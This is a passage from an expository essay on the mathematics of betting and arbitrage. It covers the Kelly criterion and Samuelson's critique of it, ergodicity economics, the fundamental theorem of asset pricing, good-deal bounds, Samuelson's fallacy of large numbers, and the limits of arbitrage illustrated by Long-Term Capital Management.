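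The full Kelly stake on a very safe bet can look absurdly large. Ziemba discusses an investor, Mohnish Pabrai, who thought a company's shares had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly fraction is 97.5% of wealth. Pabrai invested 10%, and Ziemba agrees that he was right to stay far below that, partly because his probabilities might have been wrong and partly because he had other things to invest in.

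Fractional Kelly, though sometimes treated as exact, is only an approximation for a bettor more or less risk averse than one with logarithmic utility. The usual rule divides the Kelly stake by the bettor's *relative risk aversion*, which is the Arrow–Pratt measure multiplied by wealth. Relative risk aversion is 1 for the logarithm, ½ for the square root and 2 for the utility function −1/*w*. Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, derives the exact stakes and finds that the rule is generally a poor guide to them. For a bettor with utility −1/*w*, the rule works well on the 60/40 coin, giving 10% of wealth when the exact stake is 10.1%. On a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it gives 40% when the exact stake is 50%. For a square-root bettor on that coin, it gives 160% when the exact stake is just under 98%.

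### The argument from long-run growth

Kelly defends his fraction without mentioning utility. If two gamblers play the same game forever, and one uses the Kelly fraction while the other uses any other fixed fraction, the first will, with probability one, eventually get ahead and stay ahead.

The mathematician Leo Breiman extended this to rivals who vary their stakes from round to round. His paper *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* shows that, in the long run, maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is the best way both to have as much as possible after a large number of rounds and to reach a distant target in the fewest rounds on average. A rival whose strategy never comes close to this one ends up with a fraction of the Kelly bettor's wealth that shrinks towards zero. Breiman concludes that the strategy seems "by all reasonable standards to be asymptotically best".

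*Optimal strategies for repeated games* proves a result that holds after any number of rounds, not only in the limit. The expected ratio of any rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's at the same moment is never above 1. After one flip of the 60/40 coin, the all-in player has either 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as much as the Kelly bettor, with probability 0.6, or nothing, so the average ratio is exactly 1. After ten flips she has 165 times as much with probability 0.6% and nothing otherwise. The average ratio is again 1, even though her expected wealth in dollars is much higher than the Kelly bettor's.

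It can take many bets before a Kelly bettor is very likely to be ahead. On a single flip, anyone who stakes more than the Kelly fraction of 20% has a 60% chance of beating the Kelly bettor. After 300 flips, a player who stakes 20% has about an 81% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10%. In Thorp's example, a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the Kelly fraction is 2%. Even after 10,000 flips, a player who stakes 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 1% or 3%.

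Thorp considers the objection that using the Kelly fraction is not important if it takes this long to pull ahead. He answers with two games that have edges of 1% and 1.1%. A gambler who bets one unit at a time would need two million rounds to have an 84% chance of doing better in the second game, but nobody would conclude that the choice of game doesn't matter. This is a fair reply to the complaint about slowness, though it doesn't show that growth is the right thing to maximise.

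### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades attacking that last assumption. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011) concedes that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one" as the number of plays grows, but denies that this gives him a reason to copy that person.

*The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson 2011, first published in 1971) argues that a strategy that is almost certain to finish ahead need not have the highest expected utility, because an expected utility maximiser also cares how far ahead or behind she finishes. If her utility is a power of wealth, another strategy is better for her than the Kelly strategy over any number of rounds, and the Kelly strategy never becomes a good approximation to the best one.

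The square-root player prefers to stake about 38.5% of her wealth. Suppose she and a Kelly bettor each start with $25 and bet on the same 100 flips.

| | Staking 20% | Staking 38.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing ahead of the other | 82% | 18% |
| Median final wealth | $187 | $28 |
| Certainty equivalent for the square-root player | $495 | $1,263 |

The risk-neutral bettor prefers her own stake to the Kelly stake, even though she knows it will probably leave her with less money, because when she does finish ahead, she is ahead by an enormous amount. Playing more rounds doesn't change her preference. She values each round at her own stake as much as a certain gain of 4%, and each round at the Kelly stake as much as a certain gain of only 3%, and this difference compounds over the rounds.

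The objection applies equally to people who are more cautious than Kelly. In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson described three savers who can put money into a share that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price, with equal chances. Tom has square-root utility and holds only the share. Dick has logarithmic utility and keeps half his money in it. Harriet, whose utility is −1/*w*, keeps two-ninths in it, which makes each period worth as much to her as a certain gain of 11%. If she copied Dick, each period would be worth no more to her than holding only cash. This is true whether she saves for one year or fifty, although Dick's portfolio will almost certainly outgrow hers in the long run.

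Late in life, Samuelson restated in Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money* that only people with logarithmic utility should invest to maximise long-run growth.

He also considered people whose utility has a ceiling and is finite at zero wealth. No fixed fraction of wealth is the best bet for them, and they should usually take more risk than the Kelly criterion recommends when poor and less when rich. Thorp gives the extreme case of a gambler who has $1 and needs $1,024 within ten even-money flips, which she can reach only by staking everything on every flip.

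### Ziemba's answer

Ziemba, who had worked on Kelly betting for decades, wrote his response partly because the investment firm Fidelity had asked him to explain Samuelson's objections. He concedes nearly all of them, including that the Kelly strategy maximises expected utility only when utility is logarithmic and that it can lose a great deal however long the investor plays.

He illustrates the second point with a simulation he had published with a colleague, Donald Hausch, in 1986. An investor with $1,000 makes 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%. The bets pay between even money and 5 to 1, and she never borrows. The results of 1,000 runs were:

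| | Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs that made a profit | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that reached more than $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Most Kelly bettors did extremely well over 700 favourable bets, and one in six multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but one lost 98% of her money and ended with $18. Ziemba takes these results as a case for Kelly betting with care. They don't show that everyone should prefer it, because some people may give more weight to the risk of ending with $18.

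Ziemba relies on Harry Markowitz for the theoretical dispute. Markowitz pointed out that if one portfolio is certain to overtake another eventually and stay ahead forever, it is natural to say that it does better in the long run, though an investor with a finite life needn't hold it. He also identified that the two sides make different assumptions about the investor's utility. If her utility depends on her final wealth and stays the same function as the game gets longer, Samuelson is right. If it depends on the rate of growth she achieves, the Kelly strategy becomes optimal as the game lengthens. I think the first assumption fits most people better, because they value wealth for what it can buy.

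Ziemba also argues that nobody should ever stake more than the Kelly amount, because beyond it both growth and safety fall. His advice is right by those two measures, but the square-root player doesn't use either to judge her bets. Ziemba also says that Tom will eventually go bankrupt, but Tom's growth rate is exactly zero, so by Thorp's theorem his wealth will swing between extremes forever and never settle at zero.

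The rest of the response cites successful investors. Ziemba reports that he taught the approach in 1992 to Jim Simons, who ran the Medallion hedge fund, and that the bond trader Bill Gross sized his bets this way. He also says that Warren Buffett and George Soros invest as if they were Kelly bettors, since they hold a few very large positions, though he admits there is no direct proof. These examples are weak evidence because the list omits investors who made equally concentrated bets and lost their money, and because all the winners needed an edge before bet sizing could help them.

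### Is Kelly betting only logarithmic utility?

The Kelly bettor and the bettor with logarithmic utility make the same choices on the coin, but for different reasons. Kelly wrote that his gambler's reason for maximising the expected logarithm "has nothing to do with" how much the gambler values money. The gambler maximises it because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and the law of large numbers applies to sums.

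He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. The gains add up instead of multiplying, so the gambler should stake the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected value. With probability one, he gets ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. A man who had only that dollar to spend each week, and logarithmic utility for each week's spending, would stake just 20 cents on the 60/40 coin.

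Logarithmic utility and the argument from long-run growth also differ when a bet will never recur. A bettor with logarithmic utility would still stake 20% of their wealth on a single flip, but the argument from long-run growth doesn't support any particular stake when there is only one bet.

*Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a rule that maximises the *geometric expectation*, which is the product of the possible outcomes, each raised to the power of its probability. For a 20% stake on the coin, this is 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 = 1.02 times current wealth. The post accepts that the rule is mathematically equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm, but objects to using the two ideas interchangeably because they express different intuitions. That seems right about the motives for each rule, but both recommend the same stake on any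 particular bet, so Samuelson's objection applies to both.

### Ergodicity economics

A more ambitious programme, *ergodicity economics*, whose best-known advocate is Ole Peters, tries to replace utility with growth altogether. It starts from two ways of averaging. The *ensemble average* is the average wealth of a very large group of people who all take the same gamble at the same time. The *time average* describes one person who takes the gamble over and over. Roughly, a process is *ergodic* if the two averages are equal.

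Repeated betting with reinvestment is not ergodic. If a million people each stake 40% of their wealth on their own 60/40 coins every round, the group's average wealth is expected to grow by 8% a round, but nearly everyone gets poorer in the end. The average grows because a few people win enormous amounts. Some argue that each person should therefore maximise her own growth rate over time, because nobody experiences the group's average.

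*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* applies this to the St Petersburg game and reaches an answer that it acknowledges is mathematically equivalent to Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm. The paper argues that Bernoulli's formula was right but his reasoning was wrong, because he treated the logarithm as only one possible description of how people value money. He also accepted the square root, which, unlike the logarithm, has no connection with growth over time. The paper objects that so much freedom in choosing a utility function can be used to justify reckless behaviour.

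The programme also makes a prediction that a fixed utility function does not. If people maximise growth over time, they should act as if their utility were logarithmic when gambles multiply their wealth and linear when gambles add to or subtract from it. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* tested this by giving subjects both kinds of gamble. The utility implied by their choices shifted from roughly logarithmic in the first kind to roughly linear in the second, as predicted.

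This result is a problem for the view that each person applies a single utility function for money in every situation. It is less of a problem for the view that people should maximise expected utility, which is a claim about rational choice and could be true even if people's behaviour varied with the setting. The result covers only two kinds of gamble and one group of subjects, so it can't show that people in general track growth rates.

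Peters has said that his methods will free economics from averages over "non-existent parallel universes" and direct it to how people decide in this one. The blog post *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020) calls this "just silly", because economists routinely study how people make decisions. The post also partly blames economists for teaching generations of students an oversimplified version of utility theory.

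*Meetup Notes*, which discusses Peters's argument, gives retirement portfolios that aim for the highest average wealth across many investors as an example of the alleged mistake. Aiming for that would be a mistake for most savers, but it is what a risk-neutral agent would do, and expected utility theory has offered an alternative since 1738. A saver with concave utility already gives little weight to the few enormous fortunes that pull up the average, and she can choose how little. Under ergodicity economics she has no such choice, and when wealth compounds, Harriet's caution and Tom's boldness both count as errors.

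### How people bet on the coin

Haghani and Dewey designed their experiment with the Kelly fraction in mind. Players could have used it by first staking $5 of their $25, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. Only five of the 61 players said they had heard of it. One of those five barely doubled his money, and another had only broken even after about 100 flips.

Players knew that the game had a maximum payout, but they learned that it was $250 only when they placed a bet that could take them that far. A cap makes smaller stakes sensible, because money beyond it is worthless to the player. Haghani and Dewey suggest starting with stakes of 10% or 15% and betting less as the cap gets near. In their simulations, a player who always staked 10%, 15% or 20% had a 95% chance of reaching $250. With a constant stake of 5% or 40%, the chance fell to about 70%. The 40% stake succeeds that often despite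 its negative long-run growth because the player needs to reach $250 only once and can then stop.

The real players did far worse. Only about a fifth reached the cap, and a third, including those who went bust, finished with less than they started with. The average payout was $91, compared with nearly $240 for the simple strategies in the simulations.

The players' average stake was 15% of their money, which is close to ideal, but individual players bet too little and then too much. Although tails has an edge of −0.2, 41 players bet on it at least once and 29 did so more than five times. The 13 who chose tails most often were more likely to do so just after a run of heads, as if they thought a tail was due.

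Even for risk-neutral players, staking everything on a single flip, as 18 players did, was a mistake unless they expected a much higher cap. To someone with savings elsewhere, $25 is a small sum, and Haghani and Dewey note that such a player should be less risk averse than the Kelly formula implies. But a player who keeps staking everything must win three flips in a row to reach $200, which happens 21.6% of the time. Her expected payout from a game capped at $250 is therefore at most $54. With a cap and plenty of time left, even a player who cares only about expected money should make small bets.

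Haghani and Dewey also checked the syllabuses of finance courses at five leading American business schools and found no mention of Kelly. They wonder whether Samuelson's criticism is the reason.

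## A positive average gain and a guaranteed gain

The 60/40 coin favours the bettor, but she still loses 40% of the time. Suppose two bookmakers offer better odds on the same coin. One returns $2.10 for each dollar staked on a winning bet on heads, and the other does the same for tails. A bettor who stakes $50 with each of them collects $105 whichever way the coin lands.

| How she stakes $100 | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected gain | Chance of losing |
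|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on heads at even money | +$100 | −$100 | $20 | 40% |
| $50 with each bookmaker | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | 0% |

The sure 5% appeals even to people who would refuse the coin. A bettor with exponential utility and *a* = 0.01 would turn down a $100 bet on heads at even money, and a follower of the maximin rule would turn it down at any stake. Both would bet with the two bookmakers.

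A risk-neutral bettor with only $100 would pass up the sure gain. If she stakes everything on heads with the bookmaker who returns $2.10, she collects 0.6 × $210 = $126 on average, an expected gain of $26, and she places no extra value on certainty. With free and unlimited credit, she would want to bet without limit whether the gain was guaranteed or only positive on average.

### The definition of arbitrage

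Dybvig and Ross (2003), in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, define arbitrage in terms of what a trade does to an agent's spending money, today and tomorrow. A *state* is one of the possible outcomes, such as heads or tails. Suppose one unit of asset *n* costs *Pₙ* today and pays *Xₛₙ* tomorrow in state *s*. If the agent buys *ηₙ* units of each asset, her money changes by:

- today: −(*P*₁*η*₁ + *P*₂*η*₂ + …)
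- tomorrow, in state *s*: *Xₛ*₁*η*₁ + *Xₛ*₂*η*₂ + …

A negative *ηₙ* means she sells or borrows. The trade is an *arbitrage* if none of these amounts is negative and at least one is positive. This covers a position that costs nothing and might pay something, and one that pays her today and costs her nothing later.

The bettor has to pay the bookmakers in advance, so her trade is an arbitrage only if she can finance it. With an interest-free loan of $2, she stakes $1 on each side and spends nothing of her own. Tomorrow she collects $2.10 and repays $2, which leaves her 10 cents whichever side wins. If the lender charges 5% for the period, she owes $2.10 and the arbitrage disappears.

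Probabilities matter to the definition of arbitrage only because they determine which states are possible. A free ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a dollar is an arbitrage, while an even-money bet on heads is not, even if the coin lands heads 999,999 times in a million, because the bet can lose.

### Why nobody has an optimum under arbitrage

Suppose an agent who prefers more money to less holds a portfolio *θ* in a market with an arbitrage, *η*. If she held *θ* + *η* instead, she would have at least as much money today and in every state tomorrow, and more either today or in at least one state tomorrow. She therefore prefers *θ* + *η* to *θ*. The same argument applies to every portfolio, including *θ* + *η* itself, so she has no best one.

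Dybvig and Ross don't mention risk aversion in their argument, because adding an arbitrage never makes any outcome worse. The exponential bettor stops at $20.27 on the even-money coin because losing another dollar would hurt her more than winning another would please her. The bookmakers' offer has no losing outcome, so she has no such reason to stop.

However, she gives up very little by stopping. With *a* = 0.01, a sure gain of $1,000 gives her all but 1/22,000 of the most utility that money can add.

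The proof requires the agent to want more money in every state. In *On optimal strategies for utility maximizers in the Arbitrage Pricing Model*, Rásonyi (2018) gives the same argument for expected utility and states the condition as a strictly increasing utility function. A player who has reached the $250 cap in Haghani and Dewey's game doesn't meet this condition, since another dollar is worthless to her. A follower of maximin doesn't meet it either. She would be indifferent to a free ticket that pays only on heads, because it leaves the worst outcome unchanged.

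### The fundamental theorem

A *state price* is what it costs today to receive $1 tomorrow in one state and nothing otherwise. When the coin pays even money, $1 staked on heads returns $2, so a dollar payable on heads costs 50 cents. If there is no interest, a dollar held in cash is still worth a dollar in both states, so a dollar payable on tails must cost the other 50 cents.

With the two bookmakers, a dollar payable on heads costs $1/2.10, or 47.6 cents, and so does a dollar payable on tails. Together they pay $1 whichever way the coin lands and cost 95.2 cents, but a dollar in cash costs $1, so no pair of state prices fits all three assets.

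The *fundamental theorem of asset pricing*, as Dybvig and Ross present it, shows that this failure and arbitrage always go together. For a market with finitely many states, it says that three conditions are equivalent:

- The market contains no arbitrage.
- A set of positive state prices accounts for the price of every asset.
- Some agent who prefers more money to less has an optimum.

The proof goes round the three conditions in a circle:

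1. *If some agent has an optimum, there is no arbitrage.* Otherwise she could improve on her optimum by adding the arbitrage.
2. *If there is no arbitrage, there are positive state prices.* Write each trade on the even-money coin as a pair of results, for heads and for tails. A stake of *x* gives (*x*, −*x*), so all the possible trades lie on a sloping line through (0, 0). The pairs an agent would like to get for nothing, with no negative number and at least one positive, fill the upper right quarter of the plane. The line misses them, so a direction at right angles to it points into that quarter. Here it is (0.5, 0.5), and these numbers are the state prices. With more assets the line becomes a flat surface, and a theorem about separating hyperplanes supplies the direction.
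3. *If there are positive state prices, some agent has an optimum.* Imagine someone who values a dollar in each state at exactly its state price. To her, every asset is worth just what it costs, so no trade makes her better or worse off, and doing nothing is as good as anything else.

The agent in step 3 has linear utility. Dybvig and Ross admit that she may seem strange, but she is only the simplest example, and the theorem still holds if the agent is required to be a risk-averse maximiser of expected utility. For the even-money coin, the logarithmic bettor who stakes $5 of her $25 could serve as that agent.

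Finance textbooks call the numbers 0.5 and 0.5 *risk-neutral probabilities*, because a risk-neutral person who believed them would think the market's prices fair. If there is interest, the state prices have to be scaled up so that they add to 1. Despite the name, nobody in the market need be risk neutral or believe that the coin is fair.

### No arbitrage, and still no best stake

The theorem guarantees an optimum for some agent, but not for every agent. A risk-neutral bettor who knows the coin's true odds values a dollar payable on heads at 60 cents and can buy it for 50. Although the market contains no arbitrage, she wants to bet without limit because any linear objective with a positive edge has no best stake.

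With free and unlimited credit, the possibilities are:

| Offer | Risk-neutral bettor | Exponential bettor, *a* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin at even money | Every stake is equally good | Stakes nothing |
| 60/40 coin at even money | No best stake | Stakes $20.27 |
| The two bookmakers | No best stake | No best stake |

A risk-neutral agent has an optimum only if every state price equals the state's true probability, apart from interest. No bet then has an edge, so she doesn't care what she holds.

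The *state-price density*, as Dybvig and Ross call it, is a state price divided by the state's probability. It measures how expensive money is in that state, given how likely the state is. For the 60/40 coin at even money, the density is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 on heads and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 on tails. A risk-averse agent with an optimum buys less money in states where it is more expensive, until her marginal utility in each state is proportional to the density. The density on tails is 1.5 times the density on heads, so a risk-averse bettor on this coin stops raising her bet when an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her after a loss as after a win.

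### Between a good bet and a sure one

A market with no arbitrage can still offer bets that hardly anyone would refuse, such as an even-money bet on heads with a coin that lands heads 999,999 times in a million. Economists who want to estimate the price of an asset have therefore looked for a stronger assumption.

Bernardo and Ledoit (2000), in *Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing*, measure how attractive a zero-cost position is by its *gain-loss ratio*. In the simplest version, the ratio is the average of the position's gains, counting losses as zero, divided by the average of its losses, counting gains as zero. For the 60/40 coin it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, whatever the stake. A fair bet has a ratio of 1, and an arbitrage has an infinite ratio because it has no losses.

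The gain-loss ratio also determines how much a bettor with a kinked utility curve wants to stake. If they count a $1 loss as *k* times as bad as a $1 gain is good, they want to bet without limit when the ratio is above *k* and refuse to bet when it is below.

Bernardo and Ledoit illustrate the method with a market that has three equally likely states. A share costs $1 and pays $2, $1 or nothing. Cash earns no interest. A *call option* gives its holder the right to buy the share tomorrow for $1, so it pays $1 if the share pays $2 and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral trader would value it at 33 cents.

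Suppose a trader sells the option and buys half a share with borrowed money. Her result depends on what she gets for the option:

| Price of the option | Share pays $2 | Share pays $1 | Share pays nothing | Gain-loss ratio | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | −$0.10 | +$0.40 | −$0.10 | 2 | 0.28 |
| $0.45 | −$0.05 | +$0.45 | −$0.05 | 4.5 | 0.49 |
| $0.49 | −$0.01 | +$0.49 | −$0.01 | 24.5 | 0.66 |
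| $0.50 | $0 | +$0.50 | $0 | Infinite | 0.71 |

At 50 cents the trade becomes an arbitrage. If we assume only that there is no arbitrage, the option's price must therefore be above zero and below 50 cents. If we also assume that no position has a gain-loss ratio above 2, the price must lie between 25 and 40 cents. As the permitted ratio falls towards 1, the range narrows towards 33 cents.

They prove that the highest gain-loss ratio in a market equals the ratio of the highest state-price density to the lowest, with state prices chosen to make the second ratio as small as possible. The coin has only one set of state prices, so its highest gain-loss ratio is 1.25/0.83 = 1.5 again.

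The method can also account for risk aversion by weighting each state's probability by a chosen investor's marginal utility. The logarithmic bettor who has staked $5 of her $25 will have $30 after heads or $20 after tails. Her weights for the two outcomes are 0.6/30 and 0.4/20, which are equal, so a further bet on the coin has a ratio of exactly 1 and she has no reason to change her stake.

Cochrane and Saa-Requejo (2000), in *Beyond Arbitrage*, use the Sharpe ratio instead. Their *good-deal bounds* are the lowest and highest possible prices when a market contains no arbitrage and no position with a Sharpe ratio above a chosen limit. In the option example, a limit of 0.2 puts the price between 29 and 38 cents.

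They need both assumptions because even an arbitrage can have a low Sharpe ratio. In the table, the ratio rises only to 0.71 as the trade becomes riskless, so a limit of 1 would not exclude it. A free ticket with a 1% chance of paying $100 has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.1, half that of the 60/40 coin, although its holder can't lose. Any finite limit on the gain-loss ratio rules out arbitrage and everything close to it, which Bernardo and Ledoit regard as the main advantage of their measure.

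Both methods require someone to choose the limit. Neither gives a risk-neutral agent an optimum, because even a market whose highest gain-loss ratio is 1.01 contains a bet with a positive average gain.

### Does repetition make the gain certain?

A bettor who can't find an arbitrage might try to make one by dividing her money among many independent flips. Suppose she fixes her stakes in advance and has $100 to bet at even money on the 60/40 coin:

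| How she divides $100 | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of losing overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bet of $100 | $20 | $98 | 40% |
| 10 bets of $10 | $20 | $31 | 17% |
| 100 bets of $1 | $20 | $9.80 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 bets of 10 cents | $20 | $3.10 | Less than 1 in a billion |

A risk-neutral bettor is indifferent among the four rows. The exponential bettor with *a* = 0.01 values the single bet the same as a certain loss of $26.85, and the hundred small bets the same as a certain gain of $19.52.

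In every row she could still lose the whole $100. With more flips the chance of that falls very fast, but no finite number of flips reduces it to zero, so none of these plans is an arbitrage.

A market with infinitely many independent bets is different, because she can get as close to a sure gain as she likes. This is called *asymptotic arbitrage*. The *Arbitrage Pricing Model*, which Ross proposed in 1976, has infinitely many assets. Rásonyi explains that asymptotic arbitrage is impossible in this model only if the assets' squared Sharpe ratios, measured after hedging away the risks they share, add up to a finite total. The edges must therefore shrink quickly enough along the list of assets. An endless supply of 60/40 coins fails this test, because each coin adds about 0.04 to the total. When the total is finite, Rásonyi proves that many risk-averse investors have a best portfolio, provided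 that extreme returns are rare enough and that the investors' utility flattens enough for large gains and steepens enough for large losses.

### Samuelson's colleague

People can easily confuse dividing a stake among many bets with making many bets of the original size. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Samuelson describes offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on one coin toss. They could choose the side, and would win $200 or lose $100. One of them declined because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

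The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and the colleague would lose money only if he won fewer than 34 tosses, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300. But he could lose as much as $10,000. Samuelson called the colleague's reasoning a *fallacy of large numbers* and proved that someone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to should also refuse the series.

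The proof works backwards:

1. Suppose he has already made 99 of the bets. Whatever his wealth now is, he would rather not make another. So 99 bets are better for him than 100.
2. By the same reasoning 98 are better than 99, and so on.
3. Making no bets is therefore better than making any number of them.

Exponential utility meets the theorem's condition because the bettor's wealth does not affect her choices. With *a* = 0.005, a single toss is as bad for her as a certain loss of $1.65. A hundred tosses are exactly a hundred times as bad, equivalent to a certain loss of $165, even though she would almost certainly finish thousands of dollars ahead. This is because her utility function gives enormous weight to the rare results in which she loses most of the tosses.

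Samuelson suspected that his colleague was attracted by the high probability of coming out ahead. Maximising that probability is a strange general rule for choosing, because it would require anyone to accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million.

Choosing whichever option will probably turn out better can also produce circular preferences. Suppose bet X has a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, while bet Z has a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. X will probably leave the bettor better off than not betting, and not betting will probably leave her better off than Z. But if the bets are independent, Z does better than X unless X yields its small gain and Z its small loss, which happens only 26% of the time. A bettor who follows this rule therefore prefers X to not betting, not betting to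 Z, and Z to X.

#### Adding risks and dividing them

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Together, these bets are worth as much as a guaranteed $49.44 to the exponential bettor with *a* = 0.005, slightly less than their expected gain of $50.

Insurance works in the same way. A company that insures twice as many ships can lose up to twice as much. If it also has twice as many owners, the most each owner can lose stays the same, and a loss becomes less likely. Samuelson concluded that insurers reduce risk by sharing it among more people, and that adding more risks isn't enough. Lippman and Mamer likewise find that a risk-averse agent who would refuse a favourable investment alone will join a syndicate that makes many independent favourable investments, if the syndicate is large enough.

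#### Ross's reply

Samuelson's theorem applies only if the person would refuse a single bet at every wealth level he might reach. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series of bets might be acceptable if the person would take a single bet when richer and the penalty for losses stayed finite. Ross (1999) argues in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of good bets is "both consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual".

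A bettor with a kink in her utility function can refuse one toss but accept two. Suppose she counts each dollar lost as 2.5 times as bad as a dollar gained is good. One toss, with equal chances of gaining $200 and losing $100, is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25 to her, so she refuses it. If she commits to two tosses, she has a quarter chance of gaining $400, a half chance of gaining $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200. This is worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so she accepts.

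Samuelson's proof fails for her at the first step, because she objects to a toss only when she has neither won nor lost anything yet. After winning once she is $200 ahead, and another toss can't put her behind, so she is glad to toss again. After losing once, she would also rather toss again, because a win would put her ahead.

In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) defends Samuelson for people with smooth utility functions who become less risk averse as they grow richer. Whelan notes that these people don't meet Ross's conditions, which limit how much losses can reduce utility but not how much gains can increase it. Someone whose utility is −1/*w* accepts one of Samuelson's bets if she has at least $401, but needs $1,103 before she will commit to eleven. With $500, she would accept one bet but refuse eleven.

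Much of this increase comes from the need to cover the worst case. Eleven losses would cost $1,100, so the threshold is only $3 above the most she could lose. Whelan finds that once people are much richer than that, they prefer larger packages to smaller ones. This utility function is also unlikely to explain why the colleague refused the single toss. He would have refused it only if he had $400 or less, and Whelan suggests counting future earnings as part of wealth. A kink fits the colleague's own explanation better, and with a kink his choice was not a fallacy.

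### When a sure gain needs capital

Repetition makes a good bet nearly safe, but in practice even a true arbitrage can be dangerous. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with two identical contracts for the future delivery of German government bonds, one trading in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is sure to make DM5,000 by the delivery date, when the contracts must be worth the same. To open the position, she must deposit DM6,500 in margin.

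Suppose the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000. The exchange requires her to pay DM5,000 at once to cover the loss on the contract she sold. Her eventual profit is still certain, but only if she can find the money.

If she has DM65,000 and puts all of it into margin, she can open ten pairs of contracts. When the gap widens, she loses DM50,000, and the remaining DM15,000 is enough margin for only two pairs. She has to close the other eight at a loss just before the prices converge. If she opens only five pairs, she can meet the payments and wait for the prices to converge.

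| Pairs opened | Profit if the gap closes at once | Profit if the gap first doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | DM25,000 | DM25,000 |
| 10 | DM50,000 | −DM30,000 |

Even a risk-neutral trader does better with five pairs than with ten if the chance that the gap will double is above about 31% and she opens no new pairs later. The margin rules have turned a sure gain into a bet, and whether she can lose depends on the size of her position.

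#### Investors who withdraw their money

Most arbitrageurs trade with other people's money, which makes matters worse. Investors who don't understand a fund's strategy judge the fund by its past results. When a price gap widens, they see only a loss and may withdraw their money just when the expected return is highest. Shleifer and Vishny call this *performance-based arbitrage*.

Their numerical model, expressed here in millions of dollars, has an asset whose true value of $100 million will be known to everyone at the end. Pessimistic traders would push the price down to $70 million, but risk-neutral arbitrageurs with $20 million can buy and raise it to $90 million. In the next period, either the price recovers or the pessimism deepens. For every dollar the arbitrageurs lose, their funds shrink by $1.20, because investors also withdraw some money.

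If the arbitrageurs invested everything and the pessimism deepens, the price falls to about $76 million. Buying at that price would earn 31%, compared with 11% before, but they have only $16.4 million left and have to sell some of what they hold. If they think the chance of the pessimism deepening is above 35%, they keep some cash in reserve from the start. At a 50% chance, they invest only $17.4 million of their $20 million, even though they are risk neutral and certain of the final price.

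Shleifer and Vishny argue that arbitrageurs may sell early even if investors react slowly or funds restrict withdrawals. Lenders can demand repayment as soon as collateral loses value, and a manager who fears withdrawals may sell before they happen. Arbitrageurs with spare money from other markets usually lack the specialised knowledge and reputation to step in.

#### Turning down an arbitrage

Liu and Longstaff (2000), in *Losing Money on Arbitrages*, work out the best strategy for a single risk-averse investor who uses her own money and must post collateral. They model the price gap, *A*, as a random process that is certain to reach zero on a known date *T*. Over a short time d*t*, the gap changes by:

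d*A* = −*αA*/(*T* − *t*) d*t* + *σ* d*Z*

The first term pulls the gap towards zero, more and more strongly as the final date approaches. The second adds random movements, and *σ* sets their size. Before the final date the gap can grow beyond any given size, so no amount of capital guarantees that the investor can keep the position open until then.

They find that she should often take a smaller position than the collateral rules allow, and sometimes leave the arbitrage alone altogether. Even with the best strategy, her portfolio usually falls below its starting value at some point, and in some cases she loses more than 75% of it. She may still have a loss after the gap has closed. In their examples, the strategy's Sharpe ratio averages only about two. The published version, *Losing Money on Arbitrage* (2004), adds that the strategy's early results may look like those of an ordinary portfolio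 with a poor record, which helps to explain why outside investors lose patience.

These results weaken the usual reason for assuming that markets contain no arbitrage, which is that somebody would trade on it without limit until it vanished. If the people who notice a price gap take only small positions, the gap can persist or even widen.

#### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, specialised in betting that the prices of similar securities would converge. At the start of 1998 it had just under $5 billion of capital, and that year it held more than $125 billion of assets, mostly bought with borrowed money. With assets 25 times its capital, a 4% fall in their value relative to its debts would have wiped it out.

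In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Investors around the world rushed to buy the safest securities, and many of the gaps that the fund had expected to narrow grew wider. By late September the fund had lost more than $4 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then brought together fourteen banks and securities firms, which put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

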